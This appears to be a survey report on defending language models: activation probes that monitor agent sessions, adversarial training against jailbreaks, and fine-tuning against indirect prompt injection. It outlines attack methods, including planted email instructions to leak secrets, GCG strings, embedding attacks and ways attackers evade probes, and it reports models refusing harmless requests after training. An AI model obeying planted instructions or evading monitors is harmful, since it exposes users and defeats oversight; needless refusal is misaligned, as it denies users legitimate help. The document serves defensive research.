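The headline comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, measures how well the probe and Kimi K3 find the harmful parts within a session. Kimi K3 was almost as good as the probe at detecting whether a session contained any harm. The probe would therefore add little accuracy for an operator who only wants to know which accounts to investigate, but it could add a lot for one who wants to stop an agent before it runs a harmful command.

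The probe's lead on parts comes partly from flagging more parts overall, including more harmless ones. It still leads after accounting for this, with a restricted AUC of 0.884 against Kimi K3's 0.781. Its false alarms are concentrated in sessions that contain harm, where it flagged 21% of the harmless parts, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions.

In 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions (28%), the probe raised its first alarm only after the first harmful part, and in another 168 it raised none. A service that relied on the probe would sometimes intervene after the model had given some help.

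The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%), and Kimi K3 flagged one. In this test, the language models judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token. If only 100 of a million sessions were harmful, under 2% of the probe's alarms would be real. At a stricter setting, the probe flagged only 0.09% of ordinary sessions, but its recall on harmful agent sessions fell to 80.2%. About 8% of its alarms would then be real, so at either setting the probe is better suited to triggering a second check than to suspending accounts automatically.

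The false alarm rate also depends on who uses the service. In the main test, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the automated attacker's campaign, but 6.9% of those from deployed systems. These sessions were deliberately challenging, so the rate for a typical customer may differ.

For single requests, the researchers used a public benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The probe had the highest AUC, but all three language models did better at false-positive rates below 10%, the range that matters for a live service. At the stricter setting, GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62% of the harmful requests and flagged two of the harmless ones, while the probe caught 68% and flagged 15 harmless ones. The probe was trained mostly on long agent sessions, so its weaker result on single requests is unsurprising.

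All the detectors did worse as more text preceded the part they were classifying. The probe performed best throughout, but the evidence on very long sessions is limited because only 29 of the sessions in that comparison reached 128,000 tokens.

### What labels from a language model can establish

The same judge labelled the training data and the main test set, under the same policy. The 93.1% therefore measures how often the probe agrees with the judge that something is harmful. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the probe can learn to miss it too, and the test won't reveal the error.

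Suppose 1,000 parts are harmful, but the judge mislabels 100 well-disguised ones as harmless. A probe that has learned the same error might flag 838 of the other 900 and none of those 100. The measured recall would be 93.1%, but the true recall would be 83.8%.

The judge followed a much more careful procedure than the language models in the comparison. It answered a series of policy questions about each part, in several steps, and gave a label only if every possible route through the questions led to the same verdict. It left only 99 of about 117,000 test parts unlabelled, so the test excludes hardly any difficult cases. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and Alfano and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with human security experts.

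They did inspect parts of harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. The probe's actual false-positive rate may therefore be lower than reported. However, this check can't find harm that both the judge and the probe missed; finding that would require experts to read parts that neither had flagged.

The labels are more useful for comparing probes, because every probe was trained on them. They provide good evidence that the recurrent design matches the judge's verdicts better than a simpler probe without memory, which flagged 83.3% of harmful parts. The comparison with Kimi K3 is less fair, since Kimi K3 received the policy but no training on the judge's decisions. On the single requests, whose labels came from elsewhere, the probe's lead in recall shrank from 20 percentage points to three, and it raised about twice as many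 false alarms. The change from sessions to single requests and the change of labels may each explain part of this.

Google used far fewer examples, but security experts labelled its short attacks. Although their labels can also be wrong, they provide a check that doesn't come from another language model.

Even a million labels don't help much with kinds of session that are missing from the training data. A version of Iris trained only on the automated attacker's sessions had a restricted AUC of 0.937 on new sessions from that source, but 0.698 on sessions from deployed systems and suppliers. Training on a similar number of parts from all sources raised the second figure to 0.836 and barely changed the first.

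### Replayed attacks

Beam's own refusals are fairly easy to get past. Reflection's automated attacker got it to break the cyber policy on 84 of 100 harmful goals, with up to 256 queries for each. To see how many successful attacks the probe would catch, the researchers used recordings from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had run against Beam. Shade made 15,507 attempts at 88 harmful goals, and 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded.

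The researchers replayed the successful attempts with the probe running. It flagged 1,171 before Beam began answering and another 24 while it answered. That left 87 successful attempts unflagged, or 0.56% of all attempts. Gray Swan's judge had decided which attempts succeeded, so this result doesn't depend on the labels from Reflection's judge.

The improvement is smaller when counted by goal, which matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success that raises no alarm. Before monitoring, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 goals. With the probe, it still succeeded at least once without raising an alarm on 16 goals.

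The replay is also a static test of the probe, because Shade developed its attacks against Beam alone, with no feedback on which ones the probe would flag. Such feedback can help an attacker greatly. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) asked GPT-5 for examples that a different probe, which detects high-stakes conversations, would miss. After feedback on earlier attempts, GPT-5's success rate rose from 8% in the first batch to 64% in the second half of the run, though GPT-OSS-120B stayed at about 4%. On a live service, a blocked answer would give users similar feedback, so the 0.56% is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker.

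### What monitoring costs

Even a small probe can slow the service down. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown with Beam running on four Nvidia B300 GPUs. The test software held back each token until the probe had scored it, so users never received unchecked text.

With 64 concurrent users and the probe sharing one of the four GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time to complete an answer rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds. At other levels of demand, throughput fell by at most 8%.

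When the researchers gave the probe a fifth GPU of its own, throughput fell by only 0.6%, and answers took 3.50 seconds. But the operator then pays for 25% more GPUs, and throughput per GPU drops by about 20%. For a service of this size, sharing GPUs is much cheaper, so a separate one makes sense only if the shorter delay is worth its price.

The figures come from two 20-minute runs per configuration, so small differences mean little. The tests cover only the probe. A service that sent flagged sessions to a language model would also have to run those checks, and the study didn't measure how much a language model monitor would slow Beam down.

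Reflection provides instructions for adding the probe to SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, but operators can leave it out. Beam's weights have been public since 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*), so an attacker with enough hardware can run the model without any monitor.

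## Adversarial training of open-weight models against jailbreaks

An operator can leave out a monitor such as Iris, but refusals that developers train into a model come with its weights. Adversarial training aims to make those refusals hold under attack. Since 2024, researchers have made it efficient enough for models with several billion weights. The resulting models resist many known attacks, but in a 2026 retest, a new kind of attack succeeded on 77% to 94% of harmful requests to models trained with four earlier methods.

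### The worst case for text

As with image classifiers, adversarial training of a chatbot minimises the loss under the worst change an attacker may make to the input. The loss now penalises a harmful answer and rewards a refusal. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the objective in roughly this form:

minimise over θ: the average of [ log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ]

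Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, and δ is the permitted change that makes the harmful answer most likely. If one change gives the harmful answer a probability of 1% and another gives it 60%, the inner search picks the second. If the refusal then has a probability of 30%, the loss is log 0.6 − log 0.3, or 0.69. After training has cut the probability of the harmful answer to 5% and raised that of the refusal to 90%, the loss is −2.89, and the search for a new worst change begins. Developers usually add a term for ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

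The inner search is fairly easy for images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker, and calculus can be used to find which direction does the most damage. It is harder for text because tokens come from a fixed list and can't be changed by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to a request. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used program that finds nonsense strings to jailbreak a model, can use calculus only to guess which tokens are worth trying, and then has to run the model on many candidates at every step.

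*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100. At that rate, generating eight new attacks for each of 500 training steps would take about 55 days. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had tried training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, which needs less compute, but the results were poor.

### A stored pool of attacks

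Mazeika and colleagues' solution, R2D2, reuses old attacks. It keeps a pool of 180. At each training step it picks eight, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains on the results. The model changes only a little between steps, so an old attack is a good starting point for a new one. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training Mistral 7B for 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s.

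### Attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues attack the tokens' embeddings instead of searching through words. Embeddings are lists of numbers, which can change by any amount. For example, a token's embedding might move from (0.50, −1.20) to (0.53, −1.24), a distance of 0.05. Few of the resulting lists correspond to a real token, so nobody could type this attack. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that resists it also resists attacks made of words.

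Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that R2D2 needs 165.6 million passes through the model, 708 times as many as their method CAT (234,000) and 299 times as many as their method CAPO (553,000). They assumed 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratios to about 177 and 75.

### Attacks on activations

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack deeper in the model. It shifts the prompt's activations at four layers to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. Activations represent a text more abstractly than embeddings do, so the researchers hoped that training against one such shift would protect against many wordings.

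Their main version combines these attacks with embedding-level ones. It takes nine times as much computation as refusal training, which only teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which are a better measure of what training costs.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a later variant that uses less compute because it generates attacks on a smaller copy of the model. The paper tests this variant only on classifiers built from language models, so it is unclear how well it would work for chat.

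### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, don't search for attacks at all. They train the model so that its internal state goes off course whenever it starts to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt was. For harmful examples, they minimise:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new activations)

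If the original model's activations for a harmful passage are (3, 4) and the new model's are (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.96 and the loss is high. If training moves the new activations to (4, −3), they are at right angles to the original ones and the loss is zero. They then have little in common with the activations that produced the harmful text, and the answer usually breaks down. A second loss keeps the activations for harmless text close to the original model's. Many of the harmful examples contain an answer without the request, so that the model learns to react to the content of its own output.

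A detector can also use the same internal signals. Zou and colleagues set an activation probe on Llama-3-8B to refuse as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did. The probe cut the average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers didn't know about the probe.

### The original results

All four teams tested their models with GCG and with PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose. Only R2D2 had been trained on either attack. The table shows attack success rates before and after training, along with each model's MT-Bench score, which rates chat quality out of ten.

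| Training | Model | GCG | PAIR | Chat quality | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Zephyr 7B for comparison | 69.4% → 6.3% | 59.1% → 47.8% | 7.28 → 5.74 | 100% → 42.5% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90.0% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Activations and embeddings | Llama-3-8B | 19.7% → 0.9% | 8.9% → 3.3% | 8.39 → 8.29 | 100% → 99.8% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | 44.5% → 2.5% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 8.05 → 8.00 | 97.8% → 93.8% |

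The rows are hard to compare because the teams used different requests and judges. Even for the same Llama model without adversarial training, two teams measured GCG success rates of 19.7% and 44.5%. Within each row, though, adversarial training reduced PAIR's success rate by a smaller proportion than GCG's.

The last two figures for R2D2 come from Xhonneux and colleagues and are worse than its developers suggested. Those developers, Mazeika and colleagues, reported a chat score of 6.0 for R2D2, compared it with 6.5 for another Mistral model, and concluded that the training preserved general performance. However, Zou and colleagues measured that other model at 7.60.

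Xhonneux and colleagues also found out why R2D2 refused so many requests. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the blunt, commanding style of the harmful training examples, and R2D2 answered only 17. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked for one politely. The model had evidently learned to recognise the grammar of its training examples as well as their content.

Embedding-level training didn't always avoid this problem. CAT reduced the share of harmless requests that Phi-3-Mini answered from 97.5% to 65% and left PAIR's success rate at 40%. With CAPO, the same model answered 90% of harmless requests, and PAIR never succeeded. Each test used only 40 requests, so one answer changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

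Sheshadri and colleagues used refusal training without any attacks as a control. On Llama-3-8B, this alone reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, which is most of the improvement they report. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone, and fell to 3.3% only with adversarial training.

### A retest with an unfamiliar attack

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 100 harmful requests. The comparison included MixAT, a 2025 method that mixes embedding-level attacks with some attacks made of real words. MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

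The new test was an attack in which a diffusion language model writes fluent prompts. Such a model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. In the table, "any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. The last column shows how many requests Llama-3-8B answered in a set used to test for needless refusals.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Answered in refusal test |
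|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

All of these methods appear to work well when tested only with GCG and PAIR. The circuit breakers' good score in the last column is weak evidence of robustness, because Zou and colleagues used the same collection in training.

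Hu and colleagues trace the failures to the outer part of the objective, the average over training examples. Adversarial training searches intensively around each harmful request in the training set, but that set is small compared with all the ways of asking for something. A model can therefore resist an elaborate attack string and still comply when someone translates the request into another language.

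Their own method, DAT, adds training examples by having the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts that could lead to each of 100 harmful answers. The researchers keep the 16 most effective prompts per answer and apply embedding-level attacks to them. Both the prompts and the embedding-level attacks matter, because with the new prompts alone, the diffusion attack succeeded on 23% of requests but random variations succeeded on 88%. In a separate experiment, increasing the variety from one prompt per answer to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

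DAT outperforms the other methods partly because its training prompts came from the same technique as the strongest attack in the test, although the harmful requests were different. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT cut the any-attack rate from 100% to 18%, but the share of requests answered in the refusal test also fell, from 74.8% to 46.4%.

None of these tests covers long conversations. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single exchanges, and Hu and colleagues' attacks don't build up over several turns. Sheshadri and colleagues came closest with a single very long prompt, whose success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 16.5% to zero. That test doesn't show how a model responds to someone who adjusts each message to its last reply.

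### Model size and the computing power an attack needs

Larger models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion weights. The GCG attack succeeded on 31.9% of tests against the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 39.1% against the largest. The differences between families were much bigger, so training seems to matter more than size. In October 2026, Niloy and Rahaman also found that size didn't predict robustness across seven models, and that the models' ranking depended on the method used to judge success.

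A success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. They estimate the cost of running a model once as:

operations ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

For a model with 7 billion weights and 100 tokens, this comes to 1.4 trillion floating-point operations. The researchers add up these operations over an attack of at most ten steps and record the average number per request at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

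On this measure, size helps against one kind of attack, GCG, but mostly because larger models take more compute to run. GCG needed 20 trillion operations against the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and 400 trillion against the one with 7 billion, a 20-fold increase. It runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, and each run takes about 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times the size, so greater resistance accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. Template attacks, which wrap the request in ready-made text, needed just 2.8 times as much compute against the larger model and still succeeded on 94% of requests.

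Attackers can also avoid some of the extra computation by searching for attack strings on a small model. Strings found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a closed model.

The study's most surprising result concerns Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from every stage of training. The model learns first to imitate good answers, then to prefer better ones, and finally to solve tasks that a program can check. The table shows the computation needed for jailbreaks to succeed on half of the requests, in trillions of operations.

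| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before these stages | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After imitation | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| After preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After checkable tasks | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Each stage after the first made the model easier to jailbreak. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after imitation and on 90% after the final stage. None of the three stages is adversarial training, so the result isn't evidence against the methods above. But it suggests that developers who use adversarial training should retest the model after every later stage, because ordinary training can weaken its resistance to jailbreaks.

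The attacks take little compute in absolute terms. Running GCG for ten steps against 200 requests took the researchers 3 to 10 hours on a single GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. A determined attacker could easily use several times as much GPU time. The researchers also didn't adapt the attacks to any defence, so an attacker who did might need even less.

### When anyone can change the weights

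Apart from a few of Zou and colleagues' tests, the success rates so far are for attackers who send text. Someone who has downloaded the model can also attack its embeddings directly. Zou and colleagues reported that such attacks succeeded on only 9.6% of requests to Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few changes to the attack and reached 100% against circuit-breaker models. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that embedding attacks of unlimited size broke all of their own models.

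Attacking the embeddings in this way requires changing them directly. Someone who runs a downloaded model can do that, but customers of a commercial service can normally send only text.

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, that is, continue its training on new examples, such as harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence that safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. One of the studies they cite likens fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that stay much the same. If so, a little more training could undo the suppression.

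Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which circuit breakers withstood tampering better than the alternatives. TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, struggled to do so and also damaged the model's language. In the paper's own tests, adding activation-level attacks to circuit breakers made little difference overall, though the combination resisted some input attacks better. A safeguard that does best in such a comparison may still be easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* proposes filtering dangerous material out of the data before the model learns it, which leaves less for a fine-tuner to recover.

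### Lasting resistance or familiar attacks

Researchers disagree about how well adversarial training protects against unforeseen attacks. Zou and colleagues expect training on a model's internal states to provide this protection and so end the cycle of new attacks and new defenses. Hu and colleagues think existing methods mainly protect against attacks similar to their training examples.

Xhonneux and colleagues provide the best evidence for lasting resistance. They trained models only against shifted embeddings, which no user could type, and the models became much more resistant to attacks made of words. The attacks used in training were essential, since their CAPO method cut the GCG attack's success rate on Gemma-2B by 52.5 percentage points, while the same training without attacks cut it by only 2.5. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's weakness to embedding attacks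 and its weakness to GCG, but the p-value they give (0.0075) is what a correlation that strong would produce with just four models.

Some theory supports this carry-over. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves that training with larger embedding shifts gives a better guarantee against attacks on the input. The proof covers simplified, linear versions of a language model that learn a regression task from examples in the prompt. Earlier work by Fu and colleagues (2025) suggests that training on attack strings of one length protects against strings whose length grows with the square of that length, so training on 10 tokens might help against something like 100. This result concerns longer strings of the same kind, not new kinds of attack.

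The counterevidence includes one of Zou and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a separate circuit breaker on each of six categories of harm and tested each one on all six. Each gave strong protection against the category it was trained on, but its protection against the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Circuit breakers may therefore work without training on specific attacks, but they do need examples of the harm.

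Ehghaghi and colleagues found an even clearer case in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which its developers trained on natural-language attacks. PAIR, which writes such attacks, succeeded on 75% of requests, down from 98% on the ordinary Qwen3-4B. GCG, which uses nonsense strings, succeeded more often on the safety-trained model (67%) than on the ordinary one (36%).

Together, the results fit Hu and colleagues' view better. A model's learned resistance extends beyond the exact attacks in its training, from embeddings to words and probably from short strings to longer ones. It hasn't extended reliably to new kinds of fluent prompts, and an attacker needs only one kind that works. Similarly, when Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences, most failed once attackers adapted to them. DAT shows that broader training data can greatly reduce the any-attack rate, but Hu and colleagues report no test in which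 attackers studied the finished model and designed a new attack to defeat it.

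## Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini against indirect prompt injection

Training against indirect prompt injection teaches a model to ignore planted instructions and finish the user's task. It differs from training against jailbreaks, which teaches a model to refuse its user, because here the user has done nothing wrong. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against indirect prompt injection in 2025. Most attacks built for the older Gemini 2.0 failed against the new model, but attacks rebuilt for Gemini 2.5 still succeeded 42% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 95% of the time.

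### An instruction from a stranger

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their latest email, and the stranger who sent it has included an instruction to end the summary with the word "banana". If the assistant adds the word, this does no harm, but the stranger has decided part of what the assistant does. If the assistant can also send email, a stranger could similarly instruct it to forward the user's private messages.

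*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published in May 2025, tests whether injections can make Gemini leak private information. Each test conversation contains an invented secret, such as a passport number or a password reset token. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation, and the text that Gemini retrieves includes an injected instruction to pass on the secret. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls the email or calendar tool with the correct secret.

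The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same injection has to work in many different conversations. The researchers wrote 2,000 conversations for each scenario, used some of them to develop injections with automated attack programs, and tested the best injection on 500 others. The attack success rate is the share of those 500 in which the injection worked. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three attack programs exceeded 70% in every scenario. Developing a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

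### How the training loop works

The researchers started with a set of conversations that varied in their tools, topics and secrets. They ran the attack programs against the model to find injections that worked, then used another program to turn these into many thousands of variants.

For each successful attack, the researchers needed an example of how Gemini should have responded. They added a warning to the prompt not to expose private information, ran the model again and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier that saw only the user's request and the response helped them discard any in which the model still tried to follow the injection. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with the good responses. Because a model wrote these responses, not people, they stayed close to Gemini's usual style, which reduced the risk of making it worse at other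 tasks.

DeepMind also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't require example answers to copy. Finally, the researchers ran the attack programs against the new model. This loop follows the same min–max pattern as other adversarial training.

### Old attacks and rebuilt attacks

The first test of Gemini 2.5 was static and used 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. It covered five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

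The researchers then used three attack programs to develop new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. TAP and Actor-Critic write fluent text, while Beam Search adds strings of odd tokens. The table shows how often each program's best injection stole a passport number.

| Tool | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
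| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. The researchers call this a reduction of about 47%, but it is a drop of about 47 percentage points. The static test made the improvement look much larger, at 74 points, because its old injections were good at exploiting Gemini 2.0's particular weaknesses. The researchers write that the static test alone would have misled them.

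Some of the gap between the two tests may come from their different tools and secrets. But the average also overstates the defence's effect, because an attacker can choose the best program. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar. It needed 2,160 queries to develop its best injection in each scenario, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it needed against Gemini 2.0.

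The calendar results show that the training carried over to a new tool against two of the three attack programs. They are little evidence of how it would fare against new kinds of attack, since the researchers used the same programs to generate the training data. Beam Search's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training may only have made the search harder, as the perplexity filter seems to have done.

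The study doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways and the researchers report no results for a Gemini 2.5 without the training. They suspect the newer model's greater ability made fluent attacks more effective, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to hijack. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests.

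### General ability and an added warning

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 at launch on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. This matched other top models, and the researchers conclude that adversarial training need not make a model noticeably worse. However, finding out whether the training made this model worse would take a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it.

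The researchers also combined the training with the warning they had used to produce good responses, placing it after the retrieved text, just before the model answers. The table shows how often TAP succeeded in the calendar scenario when it adapted to each defence.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (Gemini 2.0) | 100% |
| Training (Gemini 2.5) | 94.6% |
| Warning (Gemini 2.0) | 10.8% |
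| Both (Gemini 2.5) | 6.2% |

The combination worked best, but the warning provided most of the protection. The warning suits this test unusually well because the attacker always tries to extract a secret, and no user in the test wants to share one. A real user may want the assistant to give an airline their passport number. The researchers think the warning probably overfits to their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs just one extra tool call.

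### Marking which text to trust

Gemini's training relied on examples of attacks. Another approach marks untrusted text and teaches the model never to follow instructions in it. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025), in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, describe a 2022 experiment with small GPT-3 models. They put tags around user-supplied text and fine-tuned the models to treat everything inside the tags as data. Attacks meant to replace the model's task succeeded 18% to 31% of the time before fine-tuning and never afterwards. This was a static test on models that are now obsolete.

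Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, apply the idea to much larger open-weight models. The application labels each message as coming from the system, the user or an untrusted input. A training example might have a user who asks for a recipe and an untrusted input that names a dish, then asks about the origins of yoga. The good answer is the recipe, and the bad answer is about yoga. Training minimises this loss:

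loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the original model's probability, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1. At the start of training, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the good answer ten times as likely and the bad answer one tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

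An earlier version, SecAlign, always placed the injection at the end of the untrusted text, so the models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, a set of office tasks for agents, the last instruction was often the user's own request. Even with no attack present, the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Its attack success rate was zero, which is easier to achieve when an agent does almost nothing.

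Chen and colleagues now place about half of the injections at the beginning. They also generate the good and bad answers with the original model, so that training doesn't push it towards another model's style. With both changes, the 70-billion-parameter model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.7% without the training. Both attack figures include the effect of a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request after the retrieved text.

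Only this Llama model, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call, completed more tasks than its original 59.8%. Three other models lost one to two percentage points. Across eight measures of usefulness, the largest loss for the 70-billion-parameter model was 2.7 points, on web browsing. Training that model took seven hours on eight H200 GPUs and adds no computation when the model runs. An operator can also apply the learned changes at partial strength, which restores some usefulness but reduces security, without retraining.

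The trained model did much worse against an adaptive attack. On 208 simple tasks, six fixed attack techniques together succeeded only once (0.5%), while GCG, the search for nonsense strings, succeeded on 47.1%. This is a clearer example of a misleading static test than Gemini's, because the model, the tasks and the attacker's goal stayed the same. GCG needs the model's weights, which are public here.

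The method also depends on correct labels. If an application passes a web page to the model as though the user had written it, the training offers no protection. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks in which several injections, spread over different messages, reinforce one another.

### An attacker that learns

OpenAI has tried to make the attacker improve along with the model it attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 to write injections while also training several defending models. The attacker earns a reward for hijacking a defender, and a defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task. When a defender learns to resist one strategy, the attacker has to find another.

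To keep the attacks realistic, the attacker could change only a single tool result or a few unprotected files, and it received no reward for invalid attacks. The researchers used a varied group of defenders because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest documented safety training run.

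OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and the whole field of agentic coding. In these tests, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose to between just over 50% and 89%. When GPT-Red developed new attacks against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

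The second test is adaptive, but its attacker, GPT-Red, had also supplied GPT-5.6's training data. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still devise kinds of attack that it doesn't generate, although it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did in the competition's scenarios.

### One attempt and many

The attack success rates that developers publish for agents have fallen quickly since late 2025. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a benchmark by Gray Swan. The February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 results were measured without additional safeguards around the model.

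| Model | Test | Success per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's 2025 benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 5 | Using a computer's screen | 0.54% | 7.1% within 200 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 32.5% within 200 |
| Opus 5 | Browsing | 3.70% | 8.5% within 10 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's 2026 attack set | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
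| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's 2026 attack set | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

The per-attempt rate matters most when an attacker plants one instruction on a web page and waits for many agents to read it. At 0.5%, the instruction would hijack about 50 of 10,000 agents that visit the page.

The last column matters when an attacker can retry, and it can't be calculated from the per-attempt rate alone. If attempts were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% would grow to 38% after 15 attempts, and Opus 4.5's 4.7% to 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower because successes cluster in particular scenarios, while every attempt fails in others. Opus 5's results show the same effect. Its per-attempt rates for coding and computer use are almost identical, but within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only one of 14 computer-use scenarios.

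Comparisons between models from one developer on the same test are the most reliable. In browsing, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. In computer use, it fell from 7.14% to 0.54% against an attacker that optimised its injections directly on the test cases. The coding figures are less convincing because the attacker reused what it had learned from training on earlier models, which may favour the newest model, as Gemini's static test did. The newest model isn't always the safest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 a month before Opus 5, and 29.7% of browsing attacks succeeded against it.

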